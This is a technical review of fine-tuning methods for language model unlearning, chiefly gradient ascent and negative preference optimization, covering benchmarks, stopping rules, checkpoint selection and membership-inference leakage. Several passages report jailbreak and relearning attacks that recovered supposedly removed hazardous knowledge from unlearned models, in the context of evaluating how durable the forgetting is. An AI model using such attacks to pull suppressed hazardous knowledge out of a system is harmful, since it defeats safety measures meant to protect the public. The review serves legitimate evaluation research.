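# How early stopping and utility limits affect the depth of language model unlearning

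## Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and model collapse

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. The motives for unlearning in large language models are privacy, copyright and safety. Models can memorize personal details or passages from books and repeat them on request, and laws such as the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA give people a right to demand deletion. The sure way to comply is to retrain the model without the data, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for a short round of further training, or fine-tuning, that has the same effect.

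The common fine-tuning methods for unlearning damage the model's other abilities as they run, sometimes until it produces only gibberish. People who use them therefore stop early or keep a checkpoint that still scores well on other tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this leaves most of the unwanted knowledge in the model. The disagreement starts from how two methods, gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO), change the model's weights.

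### The task and its vocabulary

The *target model* is the trained model before unlearning, which can still reproduce the unwanted material. The *forget set* is the data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the *retain set* is the data on which behavior should stay the same. The *retrained model*, which is trained without the forget set, is the standard that unlearning should match, but building one is practical only in small experiments. *Utility* means performance on everything outside the forget set, including questions about retained data, general benchmarks and fluency. A *forget metric* measures how much the model still reproduces the forget set or answers questions about it.

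A model may stop giving an answer because of *suppression*, where the knowledge stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output, or *removal*, where the knowledge leaves the weights. The outputs can look identical in both cases. Surveys classify GA differently, partly because they use different criteria. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by their designers' intent and counts GA as the typical removal method, though it concedes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) looks at the mechanism and argues that updates computed from the loss on a model's outputs remain tied to suppression, even when a method carefully picks which weights to change.

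A *relearning test* can help to separate the two. The tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the forgotten items and then asks about the others. If the model answers correctly, those facts were probably still in its weights, because the new training data cannot have supplied them. The tester should also run the test on the retrained model for comparison, because fine-tuning on even a few answers also teaches a model the style and format of the rest.

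### The TOFU benchmark

Most of the experiments on GA and NPO use *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each author, with 20 question-and-answer pairs, from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. These authors don't appear in any model's original training data, so a model can learn about them only by fine-tuning on the profiles. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces. The unlearning method must then make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks).

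The benchmark's main forget metric, *forget quality*, is based on the truth ratio. For each question, the evaluator takes a paraphrase of the right answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five wrong answers in the same form ("... is Romance"). The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, each adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained model. By the usual convention, a p-value above 0.05 means that the difference between the two models is not statistically significant.

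This score is higher when the unlearned model resembles the retrained model, which answers questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly. A model that outputs only gibberish can therefore fail as badly as one that has forgotten nothing. The score is also a p-value, so it depends on sample size. The 1% task has only 40 forget questions, so a pass there is weaker evidence than a pass on the 10% task, which has 400.

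*Model utility*, the other main score, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio, each measured on retained fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Because the mean is harmonic, model utility falls close to zero if any one of the nine numbers does.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how far such metrics can be trusted in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 models with the forget set's knowledge and 30 without it, then measured how well each of twelve metrics separated the two groups. The truth ratio separated them best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much worse under relearning, scoring 0.43, where 1 would mean that the unlearned models regained the material no faster than the retrained model. The truth ratio is therefore good at detecting knowledge in an ordinary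 model but much less reliable as a sign that unlearning will last.

### Gradient ascent and why it does not slow down

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. GA raises that loss on the forget set. Equivalently, it minimizes

L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after question x. The hope, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put it, is that climbing the loss roughly reverses the original descent. But a logarithm has no lower limit. As p falls toward zero, log p runs to minus infinity, and the objective keeps improving long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

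GA's gradient is weakest on answers the model has memorized and strongest on answers it has already lost. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, the logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the derivative of the GA loss with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is now that token's probability. The derivative is only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the token, 0.5 at even odds, and 0.999 at one in a thousand. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks the gradient as p climbs toward 1. GA lowers p instead, so the gradient grows as the model forgets the answer.

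Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a simple linear classifier. Once the classifier has stopped predicting an example's true label, the GA gradient is approximately the input vector, however low the label's probability has fallen, so each further step changes the output by about the same amount. In a language model, these steps keep changing weights that the model also uses for grammar, general knowledge and the retained authors.

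Zhang and colleagues call the result *catastrophic collapse*. Utility quickly drops to zero, while forget quality improves briefly and then drops too. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set. One model, asked about an invented author's literary future, began a sentence and then lapsed into "running running running". Yin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model that had already been through unlearning with another method, and the model's average loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

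Collapse damages knowledge close to the forget set first. When Maini and colleagues used a variant of GA to unlearn 5% of the fictitious authors, scores fell fastest on the retained fictitious authors, more slowly on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. A utility test that covers only distant material can therefore miss considerable damage.

### Retain terms

The obvious remedy is to add a loss term that preserves the rest of the model's behavior. Most methods minimize a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, and two retain terms are common. The cross-entropy term is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and it keeps correct answers likely. The KL term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalize differences between the current model's and the target model's predictions on the retain set. It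 preserves the target model's behavior on that set, including its mistakes. GA with a cross-entropy term is called gradient difference, or GradDiff.

Retain terms help, but they did not make GA reliable in the TOFU experiments. Maini and colleagues found that GradDiff, which adds a retain term to GA, outperformed plain GA but was unstable. Utility first dropped drastically while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality fell, as the forget and retain terms conflicted. Some of their models produced gibberish even with retain data in the loss.

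### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and dropped the preferred answer. What remains treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the target model, so that r = 1 at the start and falls as unlearning proceeds. The NPO loss is

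L(NPO) = (2/b) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^b),

where b is a positive constant that the experimenter chooses (β in the paper). As r goes to zero this loss goes to zero too, and it can go no lower. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied, answer by answer, by a weight

W = 2r^b / (r^b + 1).

W starts at exactly 1. With b = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their runs of direct preference optimization, W is about 0.54 when the natural logarithm of r is −10. At that point r^b is about 0.37 and the whole answer is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start, but the push is still more than half of GA's. When the logarithm reaches −50, r^b is about 0.0067 and W is about 0.013, so the push is only about 1% of GA's. A smaller b delays this decline, and NPO approaches GA as b approaches zero.

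Those ratios are for whole answers, so a 50-token answer reaches −50 when log-probability falls by an average of 1 per token, which leaves each token about 37% as likely as before. Yin and colleagues point out that in NPO the derivative for a token is W times (1 − p), where W is shared by the entire answer. Once the answer as a whole has become improbable, even the tokens that the model still predicts confidently get little gradient. With b = 0.1, one token cannot make W that small by itself. If a single token falls from near certainty to one in ten thousand and the others don't change, W is still 0.57.

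### How fast the two methods diverge

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model moves away from its starting point much faster under GA than under NPO, at least for logistic regression, a one-layer model with a yes-or-no output. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent on the forget loss alone and measures distance by how far the model's logits on the forget examples have moved. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

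Under GA, each step shifts the logit of a forgotten example by a roughly constant amount c, so the shift after t steps is about ct. Under NPO, the weight W scales each step by roughly e^(−bz), where z is the shift so far. The shift therefore grows at a rate of about c·e^(−bz), which gives z ≈ (1/b) log(1 + bct) after t steps. With b = 0.1, moving a logit by 50 instead of 10 takes five times as many steps under GA and about 86 times as many under NPO.

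The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples' input vectors are nearly orthogonal, so an update on one example barely affects the others. It doesn't include a retain set, a retain term or a measure of utility. In a language model, collapse is damage that spreads beyond the forget set through shared weights, and the assumptions exclude most of this. The theorem therefore supports the claim that NPO slows down, making smaller updates on what the model has already forgotten, but the claim that NPO spares utility has to be tested by experiment. The theorem also gives NPO no natural end point, because logarithmic growth is slow but unlimited.

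### The training curves on TOFU

The experiments support this difference in stability. Zhang and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, averaging over five random seeds, and on the 1% task they scored the model after every gradient step. GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, with or without a retain term, and then fell sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, GA's forget quality also rose and fell, but it peaked below 0.05, so GA never passed the test. NPO's forget quality rose to a plateau within several epochs and stayed there.

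GA thus leaves a window of perhaps a few steps in which to stop. Zhang and colleagues report that the position of this window varies unpredictably between cases, which makes early stopping, the usual precaution, hard to time. NPO removes most of that difficulty but still needs a retain term. On the 10% task, only NPO with a cross-entropy retain term kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

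Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain term on the task of forgetting 10% of the data. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved utility, as expected, but also forget quality. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model, like the retrained one, gives fluent but wrong answers. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 improved utility further but reduced forget quality. The best weight seems to depend on the task. With weights of 5 and 12, NPO passed the forget-quality test even when the forget set was 50% and 90% of the data, with utility above 0.55.

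Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran a similar comparison on the 5% task, again averaging over five trials. SimNPO, in the last row, is their modification of NPO. Both methods include a cross-entropy retain term.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GA | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
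| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

NPO avoids collapse, but the model still loses about half its accuracy on the retained fictitious authors, the material nearest to the forget set. ROUGE on this material fell from 0.98 to 0.47, and the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.51. This loss is hard to see in the combined utility score, the single number that most comparisons quote. That score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 because the real-author and world-fact scores held steady or rose a little.

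### The early steps of NPO

Some of this damage may occur at the start of unlearning. At that point r = 1, so W = 1 for every answer and NPO's first steps are GA steps. Fan and colleagues measured the weights during the first epoch of the 5% task and found most of them close to 1. Over the same early epochs, utility fell further under NPO than under SimNPO. NPO lowers an answer's weight only after the answer has become much less likely, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

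Fan and colleagues attribute a further weakness to the same source. NPO measures progress by distance from the target model, which is a poor guide to how much forgetting an answer still needs. When they split the forget set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. SimNPO replaces the comparison with the target model with the answer's log-probability divided by its length, so the weights no longer all start near 1. When they tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on 20% of the forget set, forget quality declined for both methods, but more slowly for SimNPO.

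### Strength against safety

NPO is more stable than GA because its updates are weaker, but critics regard this weakness as a defect. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the effects of the two methods' gradients on TOFU and finds GA's larger, which it interprets as a greater capacity to remove the targeted data. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) warns that NPO's weak updates could leave undesired knowledge in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing methods tend either to leave answers recoverable by emphasizing the right keywords in a prompt or to make the model forget far too much.

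Dorna and colleagues used models' outputs to score how little of the forget set they could still detect, with higher scores meaning less was detected. The retrained model, which never saw the data, scored 0.31, NPO 0.52 and GradDiff 0.97. By this measure, NPO left less detectable knowledge than retraining did. GradDiff left far less, but its model behaved quite unlike the retrained one. If NPO leaves knowledge behind, it must therefore be in a form that such metrics do not detect. NPO's plateau on TOFU cannot show whether knowledge remains, because the curve would flatten either if the knowledge were gone or if W had shrunk until the model's weights stopped changing.

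Relearning tests suggest that much of the knowledge remains after unlearning. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods, including NPO and many of its variants, by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set. In every case, this substantially restored answers to forgotten questions outside those 20. They connect the result to the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely incorrect token, and for NPO they attribute it to the fading gradient. But the fourteen methods also included GradDiff, whose gradient on a forgotten token never fades, so a weak gradient late in training cannot be the whole explanation.

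## How practitioners choose when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Neither GA nor NPO has a natural end point, so the experimenter must choose the number of steps. In most runs, experimenters save the model's weights at intervals, and each saved state is a *checkpoint*. They also repeat the run with different learning rates and loss weights. A published result usually describes one checkpoint from one of these runs, and the rule for choosing that checkpoint affects how much forgetting and damage the result shows.

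### Fixed schedules and forgetting targets

The simplest procedure is to train for a set number of epochs, or passes through the forget set, and keep the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues ran every TOFU experiment for ten epochs, with a learning rate that rose during the first epoch and fell steadily over the other nine. In a five-epoch run, the learning rate would have fallen faster, producing a different model from the fifth-epoch checkpoint of a ten-epoch run. The falling learning rate may also be part of the reason why NPO's forget quality levels off, although GA still collapsed under the same schedule.

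For their plots of forget quality against utility, Zhang and colleagues used a different rule and placed each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This favors GA because it ignores what happens after the peak. A GA user doesn't have this hindsight, and the paper calls the stopping time "highly instance-dependent". The rule also can't be used to choose a model to release, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model, and anyone who had that could release it instead.

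Jang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, an early paper on GA. They ran GA until the model could reproduce the target text no better than text it had never seen. They measured this with extraction likelihood, which is how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one, and memorization accuracy, which is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The threshold for each was the model's average score on held-out text. This rule needs no retrained model, and training stops as soon as the forgetting looks sufficient, but the rule does not limit the damage to utility.

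### The MUSE stopping rule

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes utility in its stopping rule. The benchmark has two forget sets of real text, one of BBC news articles and one of the Harry Potter books. It measures six properties: verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization, privacy leakage, utility, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated requests. Knowledge memorization is the average ROUGE score of the model's answers to questions about the forgotten text. Utility is the same score for questions about the retain set, which for the Harry Potter books consists of fan-wiki articles about the series.

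Under the published rule, the experimenter measures utility after each epoch and stops the first time it is below the retrained model's utility. If that doesn't happen within ten epochs, the experimenter keeps the checkpoint from the tenth. The learning rate is constant, so stopping early only shortens the run. The table gives the epoch Lee and colleagues list for each GA and NPO run, along with the resulting scores. Lower knowledge scores and higher utility scores are better.

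| Model | News: epoch | News: knowledge | News: utility | Books: epoch | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | – | 63.9 | 55.2 | – | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | – | 33.1 | 55.0 | – | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| GA | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 7 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 1 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| GA with KL | 10 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
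| NPO with cross-entropy | 10 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with KL | 10 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

On News, the target model starts 0.2 points above the threshold, so almost any loss of utility should end the run. This margin is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty, since Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 50.7 to 59.9 for the target model's 55.2. On Books, the target model starts 7.6 points below the threshold, so the stopping condition already holds before unlearning begins. Taken literally, the rule would stop every Books run at the first epoch unless that epoch raised utility above 74.5.

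The listed epochs don't fit this rule well. Four of the six Books runs stop at epoch 1, as the rule predicts, but the two with a KL term stop at epochs 5 and 4. For the rule to produce those later stops, utility would have had to climb from 66.9 to at least 74.5, stay there for three or four epochs, and then drop to 37.2 or 44.6 within a single epoch. That climb is unlikely because the KL term keeps the model close to the target model, which scores 66.9. "Drops below" could also mean that utility has to cross the threshold from above. Utility on Books starts below the threshold, so the runs would then normally have continued to epoch 10, but none did.

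The News results have a similar problem. Three runs are listed at epoch 10 with utilities between 40.5 and 45.4. They can have followed the rule only if each stayed at 55.0 or above for nine epochs and then lost at least 9.6 points in the tenth. That could happen once, but three times is hard to believe. The experimenters probably used a looser criterion than the printed one, at least for the runs with retain terms. The documentation for the public code (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024; the same authors in a different order) describes one script that saves a series of checkpoints and another that scores whichever ones the user selects. It mentions no stopping rule, so anyone who reuses the code has to supply one.

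The zeros for GA and NPO without a retain term are consistent with a rule meant to protect utility, because the rule keeps the first checkpoint that fails the test and sets no limit on how badly it may fail. The test is also run only once per epoch. According to Lee and colleagues, each update covers 65,536 tokens, so one pass through the 0.8 million tokens of the News forget set takes about 12 updates, and GA can collapse in fewer. Keeping the last checkpoint that passed would have returned the target model itself for GA, with nothing forgotten.

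NPO with a KL term had the opposite outcome. On News, knowledge memorization fell from 63.9 to 49.0, about half of the way to the retrained model's 33.1, and verbatim memorization fell from 58.4 to 26.9, more than four-fifths of the way to the retrained model's 20.8. The model lost much of its ability to recite the articles and about ten points of utility, but it could still answer many questions about the articles. Plain NPO's knowledge memorization score was far lower, at 0.0, but that model can't answer questions about anything. The rule leaves methods at such different levels of utility that the forgetting scores in the table can't be used to rank them.

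### Sweeps and minimum scores

Many experimenters now choose among whole runs instead of deciding when to stop a single run. They train with many combinations of settings, score each final model on forgetting and utility, and keep the best compromise. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, for example, selects settings such as the number of epochs and the strength of the retain term this way, to avoid blaming unlearning for faults caused by poor tuning.

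Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, describe such a sweep in detail. Their forget metric is accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and their utility metric is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For NPO on Llama-3-8B, they varied the strength of the intervention from 1 to 10 and tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. They kept the configuration with the sharpest fall on WMDP and the least damage to MMLU, which had a strength of 2 and the lowest learning rate. They do not state how large a drop in MMLU they would accept for a given drop in WMDP, so the final choice involves judgment. For NPO on their other model, Zephyr-7B, they used weights released by other researchers and so relied on those researchers' choice.

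Their later tests show how much remaining knowledge these two scores can fail to detect. The configurations they chose for SimNPO and for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text, had similar scores. On the WMDP biology questions, RMU scored 25% and SimNPO 26%, about what random guessing gives with four options, and their MMLU scores were 40% and 37%. The researchers then tried several jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out suppressed answers. The most effective one raised RMU's accuracy to 28% and SimNPO's to 60%, not far below the original model's 69%. They ran these attacks only on the models they had already selected, so the results did not affect which configurations they kept.

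MMLU scores can also understate the damage from unlearning, because few MMLU questions cover safe material close to the hazardous topics. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 expert-level biology questions on such material. After unlearning with NPO, the model's accuracy on them dropped from 100% to 36%, while its MMLU score fell only from 60% to 49%.

One way to select a model is to set a minimum utility and choose whichever candidate above it has forgotten the most. The organizers of SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public unlearning competition, set such a minimum for their awards leaderboard. Submissions for the 7-billion-parameter model qualified only if their MMLU accuracy was at least 0.371, which is 75% of the score before unlearning. Without a minimum, an entrant could make the model forget everything by ruining it. But this one lets a model lose a quarter of its original accuracy, so it excludes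 only heavily damaged models.

*LLM unbranding* (2026), which tries to make models stop mentioning particular brands, uses a stricter minimum. A language model rates the quality of each configuration's replies from 1 to 5, separately for prompts about the forgotten brand, retained material and world facts. The researchers reject any configuration with a rating below 4.5 and keep the one with the best combined selection score among the rest. If none qualifies, they choose from the three with the highest quality.

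In a comment under *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a researcher describes a similar rule for developing new methods. The researcher leaves out the retain term, runs each technique until disruption to the rest of the model reaches a small threshold, and then checks which one has unlearned the most. Because no retain term repairs the damage, the comparison shows how selective the forgetting updates themselves are.

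Experimenters must also decide which scores to use for tuning. Dorna and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to keep checking the model on the forget set and adjusting it, because that set is known in advance and the task is to remove exactly that material. In ordinary machine learning, tuning on the test data is a mistake because the aim is to do well on data the model has not seen. Dorna and colleagues tune only on memorization and utility, leaving out their privacy scores, which require a retrained model. They leave open whether the scores used for tuning should be different from those on the leaderboard.

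Cost also limits the choice. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one pass of the final evaluation cost about $180 in judge-model fees, which was too expensive to run on every candidate, so the researchers used an automatic search to maximize a cheaper substitute score. For TOFU, they ran the full search on a 1-billion-parameter model, then applied the best settings to an 8-billion-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate. Published results may therefore come from settings that were best for a smaller model and a different score.

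### Comparing methods at equal retention

Even careful tuning often ends with one method ahead on forgetting and another ahead on utility. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed to bring all methods to about the same utility after training and compare only their forgetting. They do this by mixing the unlearned weights with the original ones:

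mixed weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × unlearned weights,

where a is between 0 and 1 (α in the paper). At a = 0 the result is the target model and at a = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. Subtracting the original weights from both sides shows that mixing multiplies the whole weight change by a. With a = 0.3, every weight keeps 30% of the change that unlearning made to it.

Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and retention with *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model must be given the first 5, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They choose the largest *a* that keeps extraction strength on the retained data above a set fraction, close to 1, of its original value. Then they compare extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better. In their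 tests, the scores changed smoothly and mostly in one direction as *a* increased, which makes the right value easy to find.

They considered tuning each method's settings to equalize utility instead, but found the models too sensitive. Even intensive tuning often failed to restore retention to the level they wanted, and each attempt required a new unlearning run, whereas mixing needs only the two sets of weights.

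The table shows extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after mixing, on the three TOFU tasks.

| Model | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| GA with KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Before mixing, GA scored near zero on both the forget set and the retained data because it had destroyed the model. On the 5% task, restoring retention raised the forget-set score from near zero to 0.70, close to the original 0.77, so GA's apparent forgetting there was almost entirely general damage. Versions of GA with a retain term did better. GradDiff forgot more than NPO on two of the three tasks, and GA with a KL term did so on all three. Wang and colleagues conclude that these older methods are still promising if the experimenter tunes the balance between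 forgetting and retaining.

Earlier comparisons on TOFU ranked GradDiff far below NPO. Part of the difference comes from the metric, since forget quality penalizes a model for forgetting more than the retrained model would and extraction strength does not. Dorna and colleagues criticize the proposal because a comparison based on extraction strength alone cannot detect excessive unlearning. The retention levels are also only roughly equal, ranging from about 85% to 94% of the original for the four methods in the table. In addition, the mixed model is a linear interpolation between two trained models, so training never produced it directly. The comparison shows how much forgetting survives when the edit is scaled back, which may differ from what the same method would achieve if tuned to cause less damage from the start.

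Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing could also be used in practice to recover a usable model from an overly aggressive run. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) proposes a related method to replace tuning, arguing that much of the practical burden of unlearning comes from repeated runs in search of good settings. The method searches for a good model among weighted combinations of three existing ones, and the researchers report that it often finds better models than extensive tuning does.

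### The area under the trade-off curve

*UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) compares unlearning methods across checkpoints instead of choosing one. The paper points out that the usual metrics measure a single point in the run, while the balance between deletion and utility shifts from epoch to epoch, so the result of a comparison can depend on which checkpoint is measured. It therefore scores checkpoints along the run, plots utility against deletion, and reports the area under the curve. A method gets a large area if it keeps utility high throughout, and one good checkpoint just before a collapse adds little.

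UPCORE leaves the loss unchanged and removes the most unusual 10% of the forget set before unlearning, because the researchers found that forget sets with more varied internal representations cause more damage elsewhere. Pruning might simply slow the forgetting, and a slower run tends to show less damage at any fixed epoch. The area under the curve of utility against deletion largely controls for this, since it compares utility at equal levels of deletion instead of equal numbers of steps. With GA, NPO and a method that trains the model to refuse, UPCORE had a larger area than unlearning on the full forget set or on a random subset of it.

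The area under the curve is useful for comparing methods, but a company cannot use it to choose which model to release. It also gives weight to checkpoints that no one would use, such as early ones that have forgotten almost nothing. Patil and colleagues also report results for single checkpoints, and UPCORE outperforms the other methods on those too.

### Relearning tests and the choice of model

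None of the selection rules above includes a relearning test. Researchers who test relearning usually do so on models they have already chosen, to find out how well the forgetting lasts, as Diamant and colleagues did with their jailbreaks. If two candidates have the same forget score and utility, these rules rank them equally, even if a few steps of fine-tuning would bring back the forgotten answers in one and not the other.

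Wang and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they used relearning to choose their metric. They took models unlearned with four methods, attacked them with relearning, jailbreaks, random changes to the tokens and attempts to read answers from the middle layers, and checked whether each metric's scores before an attack predicted its scores afterwards. Relearning disturbed the scores most, and extraction strength remained the most predictive metric. Selecting by extraction strength therefore gives some indirect protection against relearning, since a model with a low score beforehand tends to have a relatively low score afterwards. But this correlation is across models that differ in size, method and forget set. It may not help much in choosing between two checkpoints from the same run or two neighboring settings in a sweep, which are the choices an experimenter faces.

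A direct check would require a relearning test on every candidate. This would add a training run and a second evaluation for each configuration in the sweep, where researchers already rely on smaller models and substitute scores to limit compute.

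## The case for stopping once the forgetting target is met

Supporters of early stopping take the retrained model as the goal, and that model can usually still answer some questions about the forget set. On MUSE's News task, the retrained model has a knowledge score of 33.1, while the target model scores 63.9 before unlearning. Unlearning that lowers the score to 0 therefore leaves the model slightly further from the goal (33.1 points) than it was at the start (30.8 points).

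In a simpler example from image classification, Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted half of the couch pictures from a classifier's training data. The model they retrained without those pictures still labeled 47% of them correctly, because it had learned what couches look like from the other half. An unlearned model that mislabeled all of them would have forgotten more than the deletion required. On this view, pushing past the retrained model's level is a mistake, and it also uses more compute and reduces utility.

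### Over-unlearning and membership leakage

Continuing to unlearn past the target can also harm the people who asked for the deletion. In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker needs a copy of the text and access to the model's token probabilities, and usually looks for an abnormally low loss, since models predict their own training text better than other text. Unlearning raises that loss. If the loss ends up well above that of comparable unseen text, the difference also lets the attacker infer that the model once trained on the deleted text. Lee and colleagues call this *over-unlearning*. Under-unlearning is the opposite failure, where the loss stays too low.

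MUSE measures both with one score:

privacy leakage = 100 × (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained

The attack scores each article by the loss on its least predictable tokens. A is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so an A of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. A leakage of 0 is ideal, because the attack then works no better than on the retrained model.

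On News, the target model's leakage is −99.8, which puts A close to 0. NPO with a cross-entropy retain term has a leakage of 105.8. Since the retrained model's A is 0.47, NPO's A is about 0.47 × 2.058, or 0.97. An attacker who looks for high loss instead of low loss can therefore identify the forgotten articles almost as reliably as before unlearning.

NPO with a KL term, which also ran for ten epochs, barely moved, scoring −95.8. The other News scores suggest that there may be no suitable checkpoint between these extremes at which to stop early. The model with the cross-entropy term had forgotten too much of the text itself, with a verbatim memorization score of 1.2 against the retrained model's 20.8, but its knowledge score was still well above the retrained model's. Stopping sooner would have lowered the loss on the articles, but would probably have left even more of the facts in the model.

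A ruined model can also get a good leakage score. Plain GA came closest to zero on News, at 5.2, but its model could no longer answer anything. Such a model may predict forgotten and unseen articles equally badly, which hides whether an article was in the training data.

According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), stock refusals can reveal the forget set even to an attacker who lacks token probabilities, and someone who can query the model both before and after unlearning can use the difference to reconstruct deleted passages. The paper describes a dilemma for auditors, since a gap large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal membership. Unlearning may also expose other people's data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that it made many retained images easier to identify as training data, perhaps because methods that keep fine-tuning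 on the retain set overfit to it.

### Rewinding to the right checkpoint

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view after tracking the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the forget set and the target model's during training. The divergence rose sharply under GA but leveled off under NPO. They argue that a moderate, stable divergence is preferable to a large one because it keeps the model's wrong answers fluent.

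They also ran a synthetic experiment, with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retained ones, that was small enough for them to retrain the model and measure the distance to it directly. All but one of the methods came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps. The later steps could improve little on the forget set, while GA's predictions on the retained data kept drifting away from the retrained model's.

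Outside such experiments, a stopping rule needs a substitute for the retrained model. Kurmanji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed one for SCRUB, a method that pushes a classifier's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping its accuracy on the retain set. SCRUB aims for a high error on the forget set, so its last checkpoint tends to overshoot. Their *rewinding* procedure works as follows:

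1. Collect unseen examples that resemble the forget set. If the forget set contains only one class, keep only that class.
2. Run SCRUB to the end, saving a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the unseen examples.
4. Go back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The retrained model would have seen neither group of examples, so it should do about equally badly on both. Kurmanji and colleagues report that rewinding greatly improved SCRUB's defense against membership inference. Jang and colleagues' rule for GA also takes its threshold from unseen data, but it stops the run when the threshold is reached, whereas rewinding completes the run and then selects a checkpoint. Rewinding is meant for privacy, and *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, identifies when to stop as the difficult question in adapting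 SCRUB to that purpose.

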